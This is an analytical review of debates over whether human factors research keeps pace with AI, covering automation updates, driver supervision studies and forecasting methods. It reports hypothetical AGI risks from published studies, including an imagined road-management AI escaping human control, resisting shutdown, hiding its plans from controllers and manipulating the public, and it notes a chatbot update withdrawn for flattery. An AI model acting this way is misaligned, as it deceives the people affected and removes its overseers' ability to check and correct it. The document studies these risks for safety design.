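Endsley and Sasangohar call this picture of academic life cynical and say it could describe any science. But they concede that many HFE researchers still run laboratory studies on undergraduates, which may miss the problems of real users. They also agree with many of de Winter and Eisma's recommendations, including replicating classic studies, using larger samples, sharing data, and asking practitioners or the public whether a research question matters.

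### Measurements without constructs

De Winter and Eisma object to treating workload or situation awareness as a psychological entity, so they recommend operationalism, the view that a scientific term means only the procedure that measures it. In their 2025 response to their critics, they say that de Winter's lectures now take this approach. For example, in a clearly defined experiment, a wider pupil counts as higher workload.

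An operationalist study of the ferry's navigator might report that, after an update, officers took 600 milliseconds instead of 400 to answer a beep, without claiming that their workload had risen. Another laboratory could check that result. But the ferry company wants to know whether officers will miss more kayaks, and it can't tell that from reaction times alone. The idea of workload is supposed to connect the two. Since the evidence for such connections is weak, de Winter and Eisma have good reason to demand data for each one. But if the navigator changes every fortnight, the company would need new data after every release, or a theory of why the old connection still holds.

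Operationalism is also hard to reconcile with their wish for a cumulative science. The lumberjack meta-analysis could pool results on situation awareness only because it treated different tests as measures of the same thing.

De Winter and Eisma go further and suggest that explanatory constructs may become less and less important. They write that neural networks will be able to support people "optimally as a black box", without any theory of human behaviour. Their examples are automated cars, ChatGPT, X and Facebook. Developers tune these systems for user satisfaction or profit, using clicks and people's choices between outputs, and de Winter and Eisma think developers need nothing more.

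Clicks are good evidence of what people like but poor evidence of how they cope with rare failures. If a navigation assistant guides a million trips and needs a person to step in once every 100,000 trips, its developer has ten such cases to learn from. What people like can also be bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model had become too flattering, and said that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

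More detailed data would help, but someone has to decide what to look for. Suppose a carmaker's logs record 200 driver take-overs per 100,000 kilometres before an update and 100 after it. The car may be making half as many mistakes, or drivers may be noticing fewer. Reviewers then check recordings for mistakes that nobody corrected and find 50 before the update and 150 after it, over the same distance. If every take-over was necessary, the car made 250 mistakes in both periods, and the share that drivers corrected fell from 80% to 40%.

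This calculation doesn't require measuring situation awareness, which supports de Winter and Eisma's argument. But the logs alone would have looked like good news. An analyst who knew the older research on supervisors losing track of automation would have had a reason to search for the missed mistakes.

### Nine dials and a language model

In their 2025 response, de Winter and Eisma demonstrated the kind of work they want. They used pictures of nine instrument dials from a 1949 study by Walter Grether, who had tested on paper how quickly and accurately 176 people could read each design. The dials were for long-scale instruments, such as aircraft altimeters, which have to show small differences over a wide range.

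De Winter and Eisma gave the pictures to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. They asked it to score each dial from 0 to 100 on eight statements, including one about visual appeal. They repeated this 475 times with the dials and statements in random order and averaged the scores. The averages correlated strongly with both the error rates and reading times from 1949.

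The model's ratings therefore roughly indicated which dials people had found hard to read. A designer with 50 sketches could use such ratings to choose a few for testing with people. De Winter and Eisma published their code, so anyone can repeat the exercise.

Nine dials is a small sample, however. The 475 repetitions average out the randomness in the model's answers but do not add dials. With nine data points, even a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.59 to 0.98. The eight statements and two outcomes also give 16 possible correlations, so some could be high by chance. A stronger test would choose one statement in advance and use it to predict results for new dials before anyone had read those dials.

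Grether's paper, or later accounts of it, may also have been in the model's training data. De Winter and Eisma acknowledge this but consider such objections to generative AI exaggerated, and cite their other work with new images. They also leave open how deeply the model understands a dial from a picture.

The demonstration does not address learning automation, because a printed dial never changes and the difficulty of reading it is visible in the picture. When the ferry's navigator learned to handle five ships instead of two, the same silent screen came to mean something different. A model that rated only the screen would give it the same score before and after the update. The model would also need the version history and information about the officer's habits to predict the officer's mistake.

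Automated ratings still have the advantage of speed. Tests with clinicians after every fortnightly release could take 2,080 hours a year, while a company could repeat the automated ratings overnight. It could test with people only when the ratings changed. But it would first have to show that the ratings predict how well staff catch the software's errors, a harder task than reading a dial.

The rating model can change too. De Winter and Eisma used a preview version from May 2025, and analysts who switch to a newer model are using a different measuring instrument. If a display's score drops from 70 to 60, they need to rate the old display again with the new model before attributing the drop to the design.

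### The ten replies

*Ergonomics* published ten commentaries on the original article. Five reject the idea of a decline. Endsley and Sasangohar accuse de Winter and Eisma of picking convenient evidence, and describe the field as evolving through its contact with AI, robotics and data science. They see HFE's growing links with other disciplines as a success, but they agree that the field should have a firmer place in the development of AI.

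The other four are by Ben Peachey; Andrew Todd and Andrew Thatcher; Patrick Waterson; and Mark Young. De Winter and Eisma summarise them as arguing that the field is thriving or more needed than ever. Todd and Thatcher see stagnation in the northern hemisphere but, like Peachey, point to growth in places such as China, Latin America and Africa. Peachey and Young acknowledge problems with the field's identity.

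Some of these defenders lead the profession. The International Ergonomics Association's *CIEHF Fact sheet* lists Peachey as chief executive of CIEHF, and Hlebani's *AI won't save your spine* introduces Thatcher as the association's president. They have good information about membership and conferences, but they also have a reason to defend the field.

Other commentators share part of the worry. Peter Hancock and Gabriella Hancock think that HFE has valuable knowledge and can survive, but only if it strengthens its theory, increases its impact, clarifies its purpose and keeps faster-moving fields from overshadowing it. Steven Shorrock and Nuno Cebola, writing about air traffic control and related work, report a shortage of specialists as accredited courses close. They also find that practitioners largely ignore new research.

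De Winter and Eisma count Paul Salmon among those who think the field is thriving or more needed than ever. But in *As some things fade, others amplify*, Salmon (2025) writes that HFE should be more relevant than ever but is not, and that de Winter and Eisma give some insight into the reasons. Salmon accepts some of their points, finds others incomplete and disagrees with the rest. Chris Baber is harder to classify, because Baber defends the field's constructs as useful but sometimes misapplied, and also wants better theory behind them.

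Guy Walker and Philip Greening want a bolder critique than de Winter and Eisma's. They expect demand for HFE expertise to grow, but warn that other fields may overtake a discipline with outdated methods. They regard the lack of shared data as minor compared with this risk. De Winter and Eisma accept that they were not bold enough, but insist that missing data and code are an existential problem. They are also suspicious of the systems approaches that several commentators favour.

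The two sides disagree partly because "fading" can mean two things. If it means that scientists are losing interest, as Meehl had in mind, growing societies and conferences are evidence against it. De Winter and Eisma reply that such figures measure activity and not necessarily impact, but this reply works only if fading means a loss of influence. Researchers can stay busy while everyone outside their field ignores them, so the defenders' figures do not show whether the field is losing influence.

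*Whither Human Factors in the Era of AI?* (2025), a commentary for the American society's annual meeting, sets out to rebut two *Ergonomics* articles that seemed to question the need for the discipline. *Are humans still necessary?*, by See, Gilpin-McMinn and colleagues, takes up a 2023 article by Peter Hancock with the same question as its title. It draws on a debate, opinion polls, roundtable discussions and questions put to AI systems.

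### How much influence does the field have?

In *The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors at 75*, Salmon, Burns and colleagues (2024) surveyed 18 specialists, who were also the paper's co-authors. The specialists agreed that HFE has had only limited impact, and named a shortage of qualified practitioners, the gap between research and practice, and low public awareness as problems to solve. Most expected the world to still need HFE in another 75 years.

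The specialists rated the field's current impact on the world at an average of 4.95 on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (all it wants to have), slightly below the midpoint of 5.5. De Winter and Eisma suspect that this is too high, since the specialists were judging their own discipline and sometimes their own research. But the top of the scale depends on what each person wants the field to achieve, so an ambitious specialist could give a low score to a field with considerable influence. A single rating also cannot show a decline, which would require asking similar people again in a few years.

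De Winter and Eisma also looked at the 2024 proceedings of Robotics: Science and Systems, a leading robotics conference. About 9% of its 134 papers had "human" in the title. The conference covered HFE topics such as remote operation and collaboration between people and robots, yet the papers cited very little HFE work. De Winter and Eisma contrast this with the field's more prominent role in robotics when Sheridan was writing about remotely controlled robots. The example fits their case, but they give no count of the citations and no comparable figure for an earlier year. Counting HFE citations at the same conference every five years would better test whether the field is fading.

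De Winter and Eisma find the same detachment in research on cars. In early 2024, Tesla switched its driving software to a single neural network that turns camera images into steering commands. By the end of that year, customers had driven billions of kilometres with the company's automated driving system. In mid-2025, de Winter and Eisma could find effectively no HFE articles analysing it. Eighteen months is a short time to design, run and publish a study, but even a prompt study would have described old software, because Tesla had released several newer versions by then.

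The work psychologist Gudela Grote made a similar diagnosis in 2023. De Winter and Eisma quote Grote's remark that the field had been "strangely quiet" about AI. Grote attributes this partly to caution, since HFE researchers hold themselves to high standards of evidence and hesitate to make strong recommendations about anything new. They also tend to describe their work as research on automation in general, so AI developers may not realise that it applies to them. Other reasons are that companies leave HFE specialists out of strategic decisions, that specialists are reluctant to accept that firms put profit first, and that many of the field's methods are too complicated to use.

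Grote's description of researchers as timid seems to contradict de Winter and Eisma's complaint that HFE scientists warn about every new technology. Both could be right if the warnings appear mainly in journals that developers don't read. But their remedies conflict, because Grote wants specialists to join the committees that write rules for AI and to speak up before the evidence is complete, while de Winter and Eisma want them to spend their time on data, analysis and new designs.

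Endsley and Sasangohar cite two pieces of commercial evidence for the field's influence. In a McKinsey study, companies with a strong user-centred approach to design outperformed competitors by as much as two to one, and a 1996 paper puts the return on HFE programmes at 10% to 500%. The McKinsey figure does not prove that design caused the success, because successful companies can also afford more design work. De Winter and Eisma already accept that practitioners' methods work, and neither figure is evidence that recent research has improved those methods.

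Endsley and Sasangohar also mention Waymo, which skipped partial automation and went straight to driverless cars because people have trouble supervising automation. HFE research supports that choice. But by Waymo's own account, it changed course after filming its test users napping and playing with their phones at the wheel, so it may have rediscovered the problem without reading the research.

### Do standards count?

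Several commentators cite rules and standards as proof of the field's impact. Endsley and Sasangohar list American regulators and agencies for aviation, medical devices, spaceflight and nuclear power that have detailed HFE guidance and ways of checking that developers test their products. They blame politics for the different situation in cars, where US law does not require carmakers to pass a regulator's test before selling automated features.

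De Winter and Eisma call this view of impact short-sighted. In their account, a company introduces a technology, HFE researchers point out what went wrong and help write new rules, and the field then cites those rules as evidence of its influence. They warn that regulation can hold back innovation, and quote President Macron's complaint that Europe regulates too much and invests too little. They also note that lawmakers often weaken rules and that companies ignore many standards.

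These objections differ on whether HFE has any impact, because a rule that holds back an industry has an impact, even if a bad one, while a standard that companies ignore has none. It is more useful to ask whether a particular rule changes what a company builds or tests. A medical device maker that has to test its product with users before selling it is changing its behaviour because of HFE. It is harder to say that a voluntary standard changes what companies do when nobody checks whether they follow it.

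The field has so far had little influence on learning automation, even where regulation is strong. Neither the American scheme for medical devices nor the EU's AI Act expressly requires new tests with users after every change. The field's own standards may need adapting too. Endsley and Sasangohar recommend one that grades how ready a system is for people to use, but the grade describes only the version the assessors examined.

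De Winter and Eisma's programme also needs regulation more than they admit. They observe that power over AI lies in the data centres of large technology companies. These companies also hold the records of how people use their products, and researchers can analyse those records only if a company shares them or a law requires it to. De Winter and Eisma support their argument for studying silent take-overs with reports of test cars handing back control, a kind of report that California has required from companies testing on its roads.

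### What the American society told policymakers

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society has tried to influence American policy directly. Its 2025 *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* made eleven recommendations. Among other things, the society wanted developers to label AI output, accept liability for their systems, and test safety-critical AI with representative users in realistic conditions. These tests should show that operators can notice a failure and take over in time even when their attention has drifted.

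The recommendations repeat an earlier policy statement, HFES's *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, almost word for word. The earlier version tied most of them to the Biden White House's AI Bill of Rights. The 2025 version drops nearly all of those references, opens with the McKinsey figure, and presents user-centred design as good business.

HFES recommends that developers retrain users every time they update the software, so that its behaviour stays predictable. For a hospital with 200 users and an update every fortnight, even half an hour of training each time would take 26 × 200 × 0.5 = 2,600 hours a year. The supporting text also covers any update, but its last sentence mentions only updates that affect the AI's behaviour and controls. That narrower rule would be more practical, but somebody would have to decide which updates it covers, which is the same difficulty as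 defining a "meaningful" change. A system that learns in use might never trigger the requirement, because it can change without an update.

HFES went further in 2026, when its *The AI Danger In the Making* urged Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications, including defence, aviation, healthcare, power and transport, unless it meets a list of conditions. Developers would have to show that the system works in its intended setting, that someone or something can detect and correct unexpected behaviour, and that the people overseeing it can understand its actions and respond to its errors. The appeal followed the US government's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over using the company's AI without constraints.

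The society bases part of this appeal on the claim that AI cannot yet work reliably where lives are at stake. That claim is too sweeping, since Waymo's cars already carry passengers without a driver. The case for testing does not depend on it, because even a very capable system can confuse the people who oversee it.

The government has shown little sign of following this advice. The White House received more than 10,000 responses to its call for ideas, and the action plan it published in July 2025 concentrated on removing regulation and building data centres. The plan supported better evaluation of AI, but it did not require developers to retrain users after updates or make them liable for their systems. Congress has not passed the prohibition the society asked for in 2026. Endsley and Sasangohar report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has been working with HFE specialists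 on its AI standards, which is the clearest sign that the field has access to government.

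## Can people keep an accurate picture of a system that changes?

The American society's advice to retrain users after every update assumes that people can learn what has changed and adjust their habits. If they can, better displays and refresher training may be enough. Otherwise, someone has to restrict the changes or reorganise the work so that it depends less on what people know about the machine.

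### Fewer errors, but more of them missed

Suppose software decides 1,000 insurance claims a week, 800 of them easy and 200 hard. An operator has time to check only 200 claims, so she checks the hard ones and catches every error in them. The developer then releases an update.

| | Errors in easy claims | Errors in hard claims | Total errors | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 16 (2%) | 20 (10%) | 36 | 16 |
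| After the update | 24 (3%) | 2 (1%) | 26 | 24 |

The software makes fewer errors, but the operator misses 50% more than before, because most of the remaining errors are in claims that nobody checks.

An operator who knew the new rates would check easy claims instead. But 200 random checks of those claims would find only six errors, so 20 would still get through. An accurate picture undoes only half of the damage. The other half remains because errors have become harder to find. Before the update, one in ten checks of the hard claims found an error. Now, even among the easy claims, the best place to look, only three in 100 checks do. The operator would need about 333 checks a week to get back to 16 missed errors.

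The operator is also unlikely to notice the problem. The weekly checks now find two errors instead of 20, which looks like a large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 3%, the operator would have to check about 3,800 easy claims from each version, nearly five weeks' worth.

Researchers can be misled in the same way if they test only one kind of case. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, using only prime numbers, and accuracy fell from 98% to 2%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then tried non-prime numbers and found that the model had mostly switched from answering "prime" to "not prime". A test using only non-prime numbers would have shown a large improvement.

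### Compatible and incompatible updates

The best experimental evidence on updates comes from *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). Hired online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's label or give up the chance of a reward to get the correct answer. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The researchers set the true labels at random so that workers couldn't get better at the task itself. Workers could only learn when to trust Marvin, using the reward they received after each object.

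Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern. It might fail on every blue square, for example. At that accuracy, a worker who accepted everything would on average earn nothing:

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object

Each worker saw 150 objects. After the 75th, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the update was compatible, meaning that it added no new errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For another group, the update was incompatible, and Marvin began to fail on some objects it used to get right. For a third group, Marvin's error pattern stayed the same.

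Workers with the compatible update scored better than they would have without an update. Workers with the incompatible update scored worse than they would have if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn the new pattern. Their scores later levelled off again.

The size of the penalty partly explains this result. A worker who always knew when Marvin was wrong would earn $2.40 from 75 objects at 80% accuracy and $2.55 at 85%. The update could therefore add at most 15 cents, and a single wrongly accepted label would wipe that out. Where mistakes do little harm, the gains from a better but incompatible model might soon outweigh the losses. The workers also had the unusual advantage of learning the outcome of every decision, whereas the operator checking claims gets no feedback on the ones left unchecked.

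Bansal and colleagues also scored the compatibility of ordinary retraining as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new models were more accurate overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Most product updates change a model less than a 25-fold increase in data does, so these scores are probably lower than a typical release would get.

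A developer can train for compatibility by making new errors more expensive. If *L* is the usual penalty for a poor prediction, the revised penalty is:

- *L* × (1 + λ) for a case the old model got right
- *L* for any other case

Setting λ to 1 doubles the penalty for an error on a case that the old model handled correctly. According to *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), the longer version of the paper, this approach gave developers a range of trade-offs between compatibility and accuracy on all three tasks. The first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, and later gains reduced it more.

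A high score does not guarantee a safe update, however, because the new errors may fall where people have stopped looking. The claims software got 964 claims right before its update. If it kept all its old errors on easy claims and added eight new ones, it would still get 956 of those 964 right, a score of 99%, but the operator would miss all eight new errors.

In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), Martinez, Gal and colleagues therefore fitted the training penalty to individual users. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users. But colleagues would then be using different models, and testers would have to check all of them after each update.

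### What drivers know about their cars

Drivers of partly automated cars offer the longest record of ordinary people supervising software that keeps changing. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers in early 2022. All could use Autopilot, which is meant for highways, and 82% also had a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which drives on city streets.

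Forty-seven drivers said they were more aware of their surroundings with Autopilot because they no longer had to make constant small corrections. But 46 said they became complacent, and 15 said they let their minds wander or drove while tired. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley gives the first two figures as 46% and 45% and takes them as a sign that people misjudge their own awareness.

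The figures can't show that by themselves. Nordhoff and colleagues counted who brought up each subject, and 47 and 46 add up to fewer than 103, so the two groups need not overlap. Endsley's other explanation is more convincing. Autopilot may make awareness more variable, improving it when drivers use their spare attention to look around and reducing it when their attention wanders. For a 2017 study, Endsley kept a record of six months with a Tesla Model S, and also found confusion over which mode the car was in and difficulty forming a mental model of it. The study covered only one driver, who is an expert on awareness.

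In city driving, by contrast, FSD Beta made mistakes so often that drivers had to stay ready, and 25 of them said it increased their workload. One reported 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip. Thirty-one said they were readier to take over than with Autopilot. Drivers seemed to adjust to each system's reliability, at least when one system failed several times a mile.

De Winter and Eisma use these interviews as evidence against the field's warnings about automation, but they mention the improved awareness and leave out the complacency. They also cite *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), in which Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT analysed video of drivers. Among 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, the team found 8,729 "tricky situations" and judged that the driver had responded in time in every one. According to Rei's summary, *MIT Study*, drivers acted before the problem developed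 in about 91% of cases.

This is good evidence that attentive supervision is possible, but the analysis looks only at disengagements. If a driver fails to notice a hazard and the car happens to get past it, Autopilot stays on and the analysis misses the lapse. Take-over logs have the same weakness. The study's drivers also covered only about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. Seeing no failures over that distance is compatible with a true rate of one every 37,500 miles or so, which would matter a great deal across a large fleet.

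The drivers may not have been typical either. According to The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, some were screened and trained by MIT, while others were Tesla owners who had volunteered through online forums and similar channels. A different MIT analysis of 290 disengagements, reported by InsideEVs, found that drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on. Drivers who look away more can still respond in time, provided they know when it is safe to look away.

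Fridman's team suggested that drivers stayed vigilant because they had learned the system's limits by using it, and because it got into trouble often enough to stop them trusting it too much. Updates can weaken both protections, since they can change the limits, and a version that gets into trouble less often gives drivers fewer reminders. Someone who said they had taken part in the study wrote, under Rei's summary, that they still watched Autopilot near exits, where it "used to be bad". Watching for a fault that the developer has fixed does little harm, but a new fault in a place the driver has learned to ignore is far more dangerous.

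### Drivers before and after a release

In a field trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024, *Rinse and repeat*) lent two Volvos to 29 drivers for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane while the driver supervises. A dealer updated the software twice during the trial, which the researchers had not requested, and this gave them an unplanned comparison. Ten people drove before the first update, ten between the two, and nine after both.

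The first update kept the automatic steering on in places where it used to drop out, such as curves and tunnels. The second made the reminder to hold the wheel more urgent, with a red symbol and escalating tones.

In the two earlier groups, drivers using Pilot Assist were mostly attentive for the first two weeks and more distracted in the next two. The last group was distracted from the start, but its members took their hands off the wheel for shorter periods. Before the updates, the average hands-off period grew from 5.4 to 11.1 seconds over the four weeks. After both updates, it was 4.1 seconds at first and 3.8 later. The stronger reminder may have helped shorten these periods, though drivers still let go of the wheel.

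Reagan and colleagues could not separate the effect of the updates from other differences between the groups. The last group drove about twice as much on the roads studied, and its training had stressed the benefits of the automation. More importantly, each of the three groups drove only one version, so the results don't show how any driver would have coped with the change.

Tesla's later software makes that question more pressing. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the FSD releases after Tesla switched to a single neural network. Version 13 handled construction zones and cyclists better, and version 14 gives drivers far fewer prompts to intervene. Drivers who used those prompts as a cue to look up now need a different cue.

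Drivers can't easily guess where such a system will be weak. *Evaluating Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, which describes tests done for the US Department of Transportation, found that the system performed worst in seemingly simple situations, such as detecting that the car was leaving its lane. Updates may also introduce hidden safety problems, according to the report. A driver who pays attention only when the road looks difficult could miss failures on easy roads, just as the operator who checks only hard claims could miss errors in easy ones.

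Tesla has the largest body of data on FSD. Its *Article 39*, a case for approval in Europe, reports 513 million lane changes in North America, and in only 2.5% of them the car had warned the driver about inattention in the preceding seven seconds. Tesla also reports 67% fewer signs of fatigue on highways with FSD than when people drove its cars themselves. The company acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic or time of day, so drivers may have been using FSD in easier conditions. A camera can detect whether a driver is looking at the road, but not whether the driver knows what this month's version tends to get wrong. Comparing how quickly drivers correct the system's mistakes in the weeks before and after each release would be more informative, and Tesla is well placed to do it.

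### How trust follows reliability

In a 1992 experiment, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which a pump sometimes became faulty. Trust fell when a fault appeared and recovered only gradually. If trust in updated software also lags behind its performance, people will at first rely too much on a worse version and too little on a repaired one.

Change can also keep people alert. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave people a simple flight simulation in which automation monitored the engine gauges, and asked them to catch any malfunctions it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated every ten minutes between about 56% and 88% for others. People caught about 82% of the missed malfunctions when reliability varied, compared with about 33% when it was constant.

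That result suggests that stable automation is not always easier to supervise. People can learn where a stable system fails, but they can also stop checking it. The variable system in this experiment failed often enough for people to see that it was unreliable, and they only had to watch the gauges more closely, not work out which kinds of case had become risky. People get no such warning when an update moves a few rare errors from hard claims to easy ones, and it isn't obvious how they should respond.

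Participants in experiments like these see failures every few minutes and know that someone is studying them. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers often examine trust in AI too narrowly, and calls for more naturalistic methods. The Tesla interviews are a step toward such methods. In both the interviews and the experiments, people watched a system closely when it failed often. The interviews give much less reason to expect people to notice a small change in a system that rarely fails.

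### When the machine is learning from its supervisor

The person and the machine can also adapt to each other. This can go well, as when handwriting software learns someone's letters while that person learns to write more legibly for it. But if each adjusts without accounting for the other's changes, both may correct the same fault.

Suppose a ferry's navigator turns ten seconds late. After each trip, the officer corrects for a fraction *p* of the error by ordering turns earlier, and the navigator learns to correct for a fraction *q*. The next error is:

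new error = old error × (1 − *p* − *q*)

If only the officer adapts, with *p* = 0.8, the error falls from ten seconds to two and then to 0.4. If both correct for 80% of the error, the next turn is six seconds early and the one after that 3.6 seconds late, so they take longer to get the timing right than the officer would alone. The officer would also have trouble forming a picture of the navigator, because half of what they saw would be a response to their own earlier orders. Releasing the navigator's changes at known intervals would give the officer time to adapt between them.

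Tesla's drivers are part of a slower loop of this kind, since *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* describes their interventions as a signal for training the network. If the cars make 1,000 mistakes and drivers correct 80% of them, the company gets 800 training examples. If better software halves the mistakes to 500 but drivers become complacent and correct only 40%, it gets 200. The other 300 look like places where the driver was content with the car's driving. Unless the company finds these mistakes in some other way, lapses in supervision make them harder to train away as well as more dangerous.

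### What kind of notice helps?

At present, people often have to find out for themselves what an update has changed. The Volvo dealer's paperwork confirmed the updates but gave little detail. It took a researcher who already knew the system to notice, on a test drive, that the steering stayed on longer.

People do notice changes that interrupt them. After a Tesla update in December 2023 made Autopilot's attention alerts more frequent, one owner complained of getting an alert for a brief look at the side mirror, Quartz reported. Drivers get no such interruption when an update changes what the software gets wrong.

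How a notice is worded could matter as much as whether there is one. The developer of the claims software could truthfully announce that accuracy had risen from 96.4% to 97.4%, but an operator might then check fewer claims, which would make things worse. A notice that read "Easy claims: 3 errors in 100 (was 2). Hard claims: 1 in 100 (was 10)" would show the operator where to look. The operator would still miss 20 errors a week unless the employer also allowed more time for checking, so a better notice is only part of the remedy.

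None of the studies above compared different notices after an update. Bansal's game would be a convenient place to start. At the 75th object, researchers could tell one group of workers nothing, give a second the new overall accuracy, give a third the new error pattern, and let a fourth practise on a few of the new errors. They could then repeat the test with rare errors and delayed or no feedback.

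Late feedback matters most for people who supervise AI agents. A driver usually learns within seconds that the car has made a mistake, but someone who approves an agent's code may not hear about a bug for months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model several times. These supervisors are therefore likely to find it harder than drivers do to keep up with changes in the system.

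## Can the field's methods predict failures in systems that do not yet exist?

Specialists who study whole work systems think their methods can help designers foresee a system's mistakes, even before anyone has built it. That would help supervisors who hear about mistakes months late. De Winter and Eisma suspect that systems thinking is a trap, in which "everything relates to everything and nothing is empirically testable". They cite James Reason, who did much to popularise systemic explanations of accidents and later asked whether investigators were casting the net too widely.

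### Breaking a link

One forecasting method starts from the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which describes a system as three networks. The task network shows which tasks depend on each other, the social network shows which people, machines and organisations communicate, and the information network shows what information they need. The analyst combines the networks into a table of the information that must pass along each link. In the "broken links" version, which Stanton and Harvey published in 2017, the analyst then removes one piece of information at a time and records what could go wrong.

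McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, applied this to MILTON, an imaginary AGI that runs the roads of an Australian state in about 2050. MILTON controls automated cars, road signs and surveillance. A team of technicians monitors it, and some people still drive themselves. The researchers imagined the system in three online workshops, then spent two days drawing its networks, which contained five main tasks, 33 agents and 41 pieces of information.

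One link works as follows:

1. The task network has a link from operating the roads to operating MILTON, because events on the roads affect what MILTON should do next.
2. The table lists crash and injury data among the information that passes along this link.
3. The analyst supposes that these data never arrive.
4. MILTON then doesn't learn about new kinds of crash and fails to respond to them, so people keep getting hurt.
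5. The team records a safety risk, and notes whether it would hold back MILTON's learning, improvements to the roads, or both.
6. The team looks for a control, such as making sure that the data MILTON learns from are complete. Police reports show how a gap could arise, since officers often collect crash data for legal purposes and not for prevention.

The result describes what might follow if the data went missing, but gives no estimate of how likely that loss is or how many people would be hurt.

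Information can also arrive late or be wrong. The Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS) covers more of these possibilities. The analyst checks each task in the network against a list of ways it can go wrong, then asks how each failure would affect connected tasks. Suppose hospitals send MILTON their injury figures three months late. MILTON, which also has to keep the public informed, might then announce that a new speed limit is working while injuries are rising. In Net-HARMS, a knock-on effect like this is called an emergent risk.

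Work Domain Analysis-Broken Nodes uses the map of purposes, values, functions and equipment from cognitive work analysis. The analyst treats one item on the map as broken and traces the effects on the others. In the ambulance service, breaking "fair cover across districts" would prompt the analyst to ask who would notice longer waits in the villages.

### A road manager and a combat aircraft

McLean and colleagues identified 363 risks for MILTON, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents. A risk can belong to several categories, so the rows below overlap.

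| Kind of risk | Links between tasks | Links between agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON removes itself from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON's self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The public relations risks are the most original result. If MILTON reports too little about its performance, people may come to distrust it and have it removed, a danger that earlier research on AGI had not identified. The risks to human control are more familiar. One is that MILTON doesn't pass its plans to its controllers, who then can't check them. McLean and colleagues connect such risks to Nick Bostrom's argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent would resist being switched off, whatever its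 main goal.

The team coded 176 of the 363 risks as ones that could hold back MILTON's own learning. The method therefore treats learning mainly as a benefit that missing data can interrupt. But a machine can also learn something harmful from complete data. With full crash records and a goal of fewer deaths, MILTON might learn to make cycling so inconvenient that people give it up, even though every link is working.

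The researchers did think of dangers like this. They suggest that MILTON might run a social media campaign to get human drivers off the road, or influence insurers to raise those drivers' premiums. They found these dangers by noticing that MILTON would have to reach many road users through apps and social media and imagining how it might exploit that, rather than by breaking links. The networks were useful here as a prompt for discussion.

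Work domain analysis seems better suited to finding harmful goals, because its map includes values that a machine might sacrifice. In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) applied the broken-nodes method to an AGI-run combat aircraft. They warned of risks from the AGI's pursuit of its goals, and also that it could become too intelligent for people to manage. A fuller study by Salmon, Baber and colleagues, *When tomorrow comes*, added the broken-links method and sorted the risks into five categories: poor performance, misaligned goals, superintelligence, excessive control, and enfeeblement, in which people lose abilities they have handed over to the machine. The team thought existing defence design processes could manage most of the performance risks, but that conventional safety management had never dealt with misaligned goals or superintelligence.

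The proposed controls apply to AGI developers, the AGI itself and the wider system around it. The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* gives examples such as "common sense" and decision rules built into the AGI, and regulation and monitoring outside it. For MILTON, McLean and colleagues suggest limits on how high or low a priority it can give each task, and a display that shows its controllers what it is aware of and planning. The priority limits are specific enough to build and test, but "common sense" is far too vague.

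### Scoring a hazard list

A forecasting method should be reliable, meaning that the same analyst gets similar results on different occasions and different analysts agree. It should also be valid, meaning that the risks it identifies are real. *Making ergonomics accountable* (2021) calls the expectation of reliability "still somewhat alien" to the field, although occupational psychologists routinely require it of their tests.

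Researchers usually test validity by comparing an analyst's list of risks with an expert's. Suppose an expert considers 40 of 200 possible risks real, and an analyst lists 20 of those 40 plus 16 of the other 160.

| | Expert counts it as a risk | Expert does not |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst lists it | 20 hits | 16 false alarms |
| Analyst leaves it out | 20 misses | 144 correct rejections |

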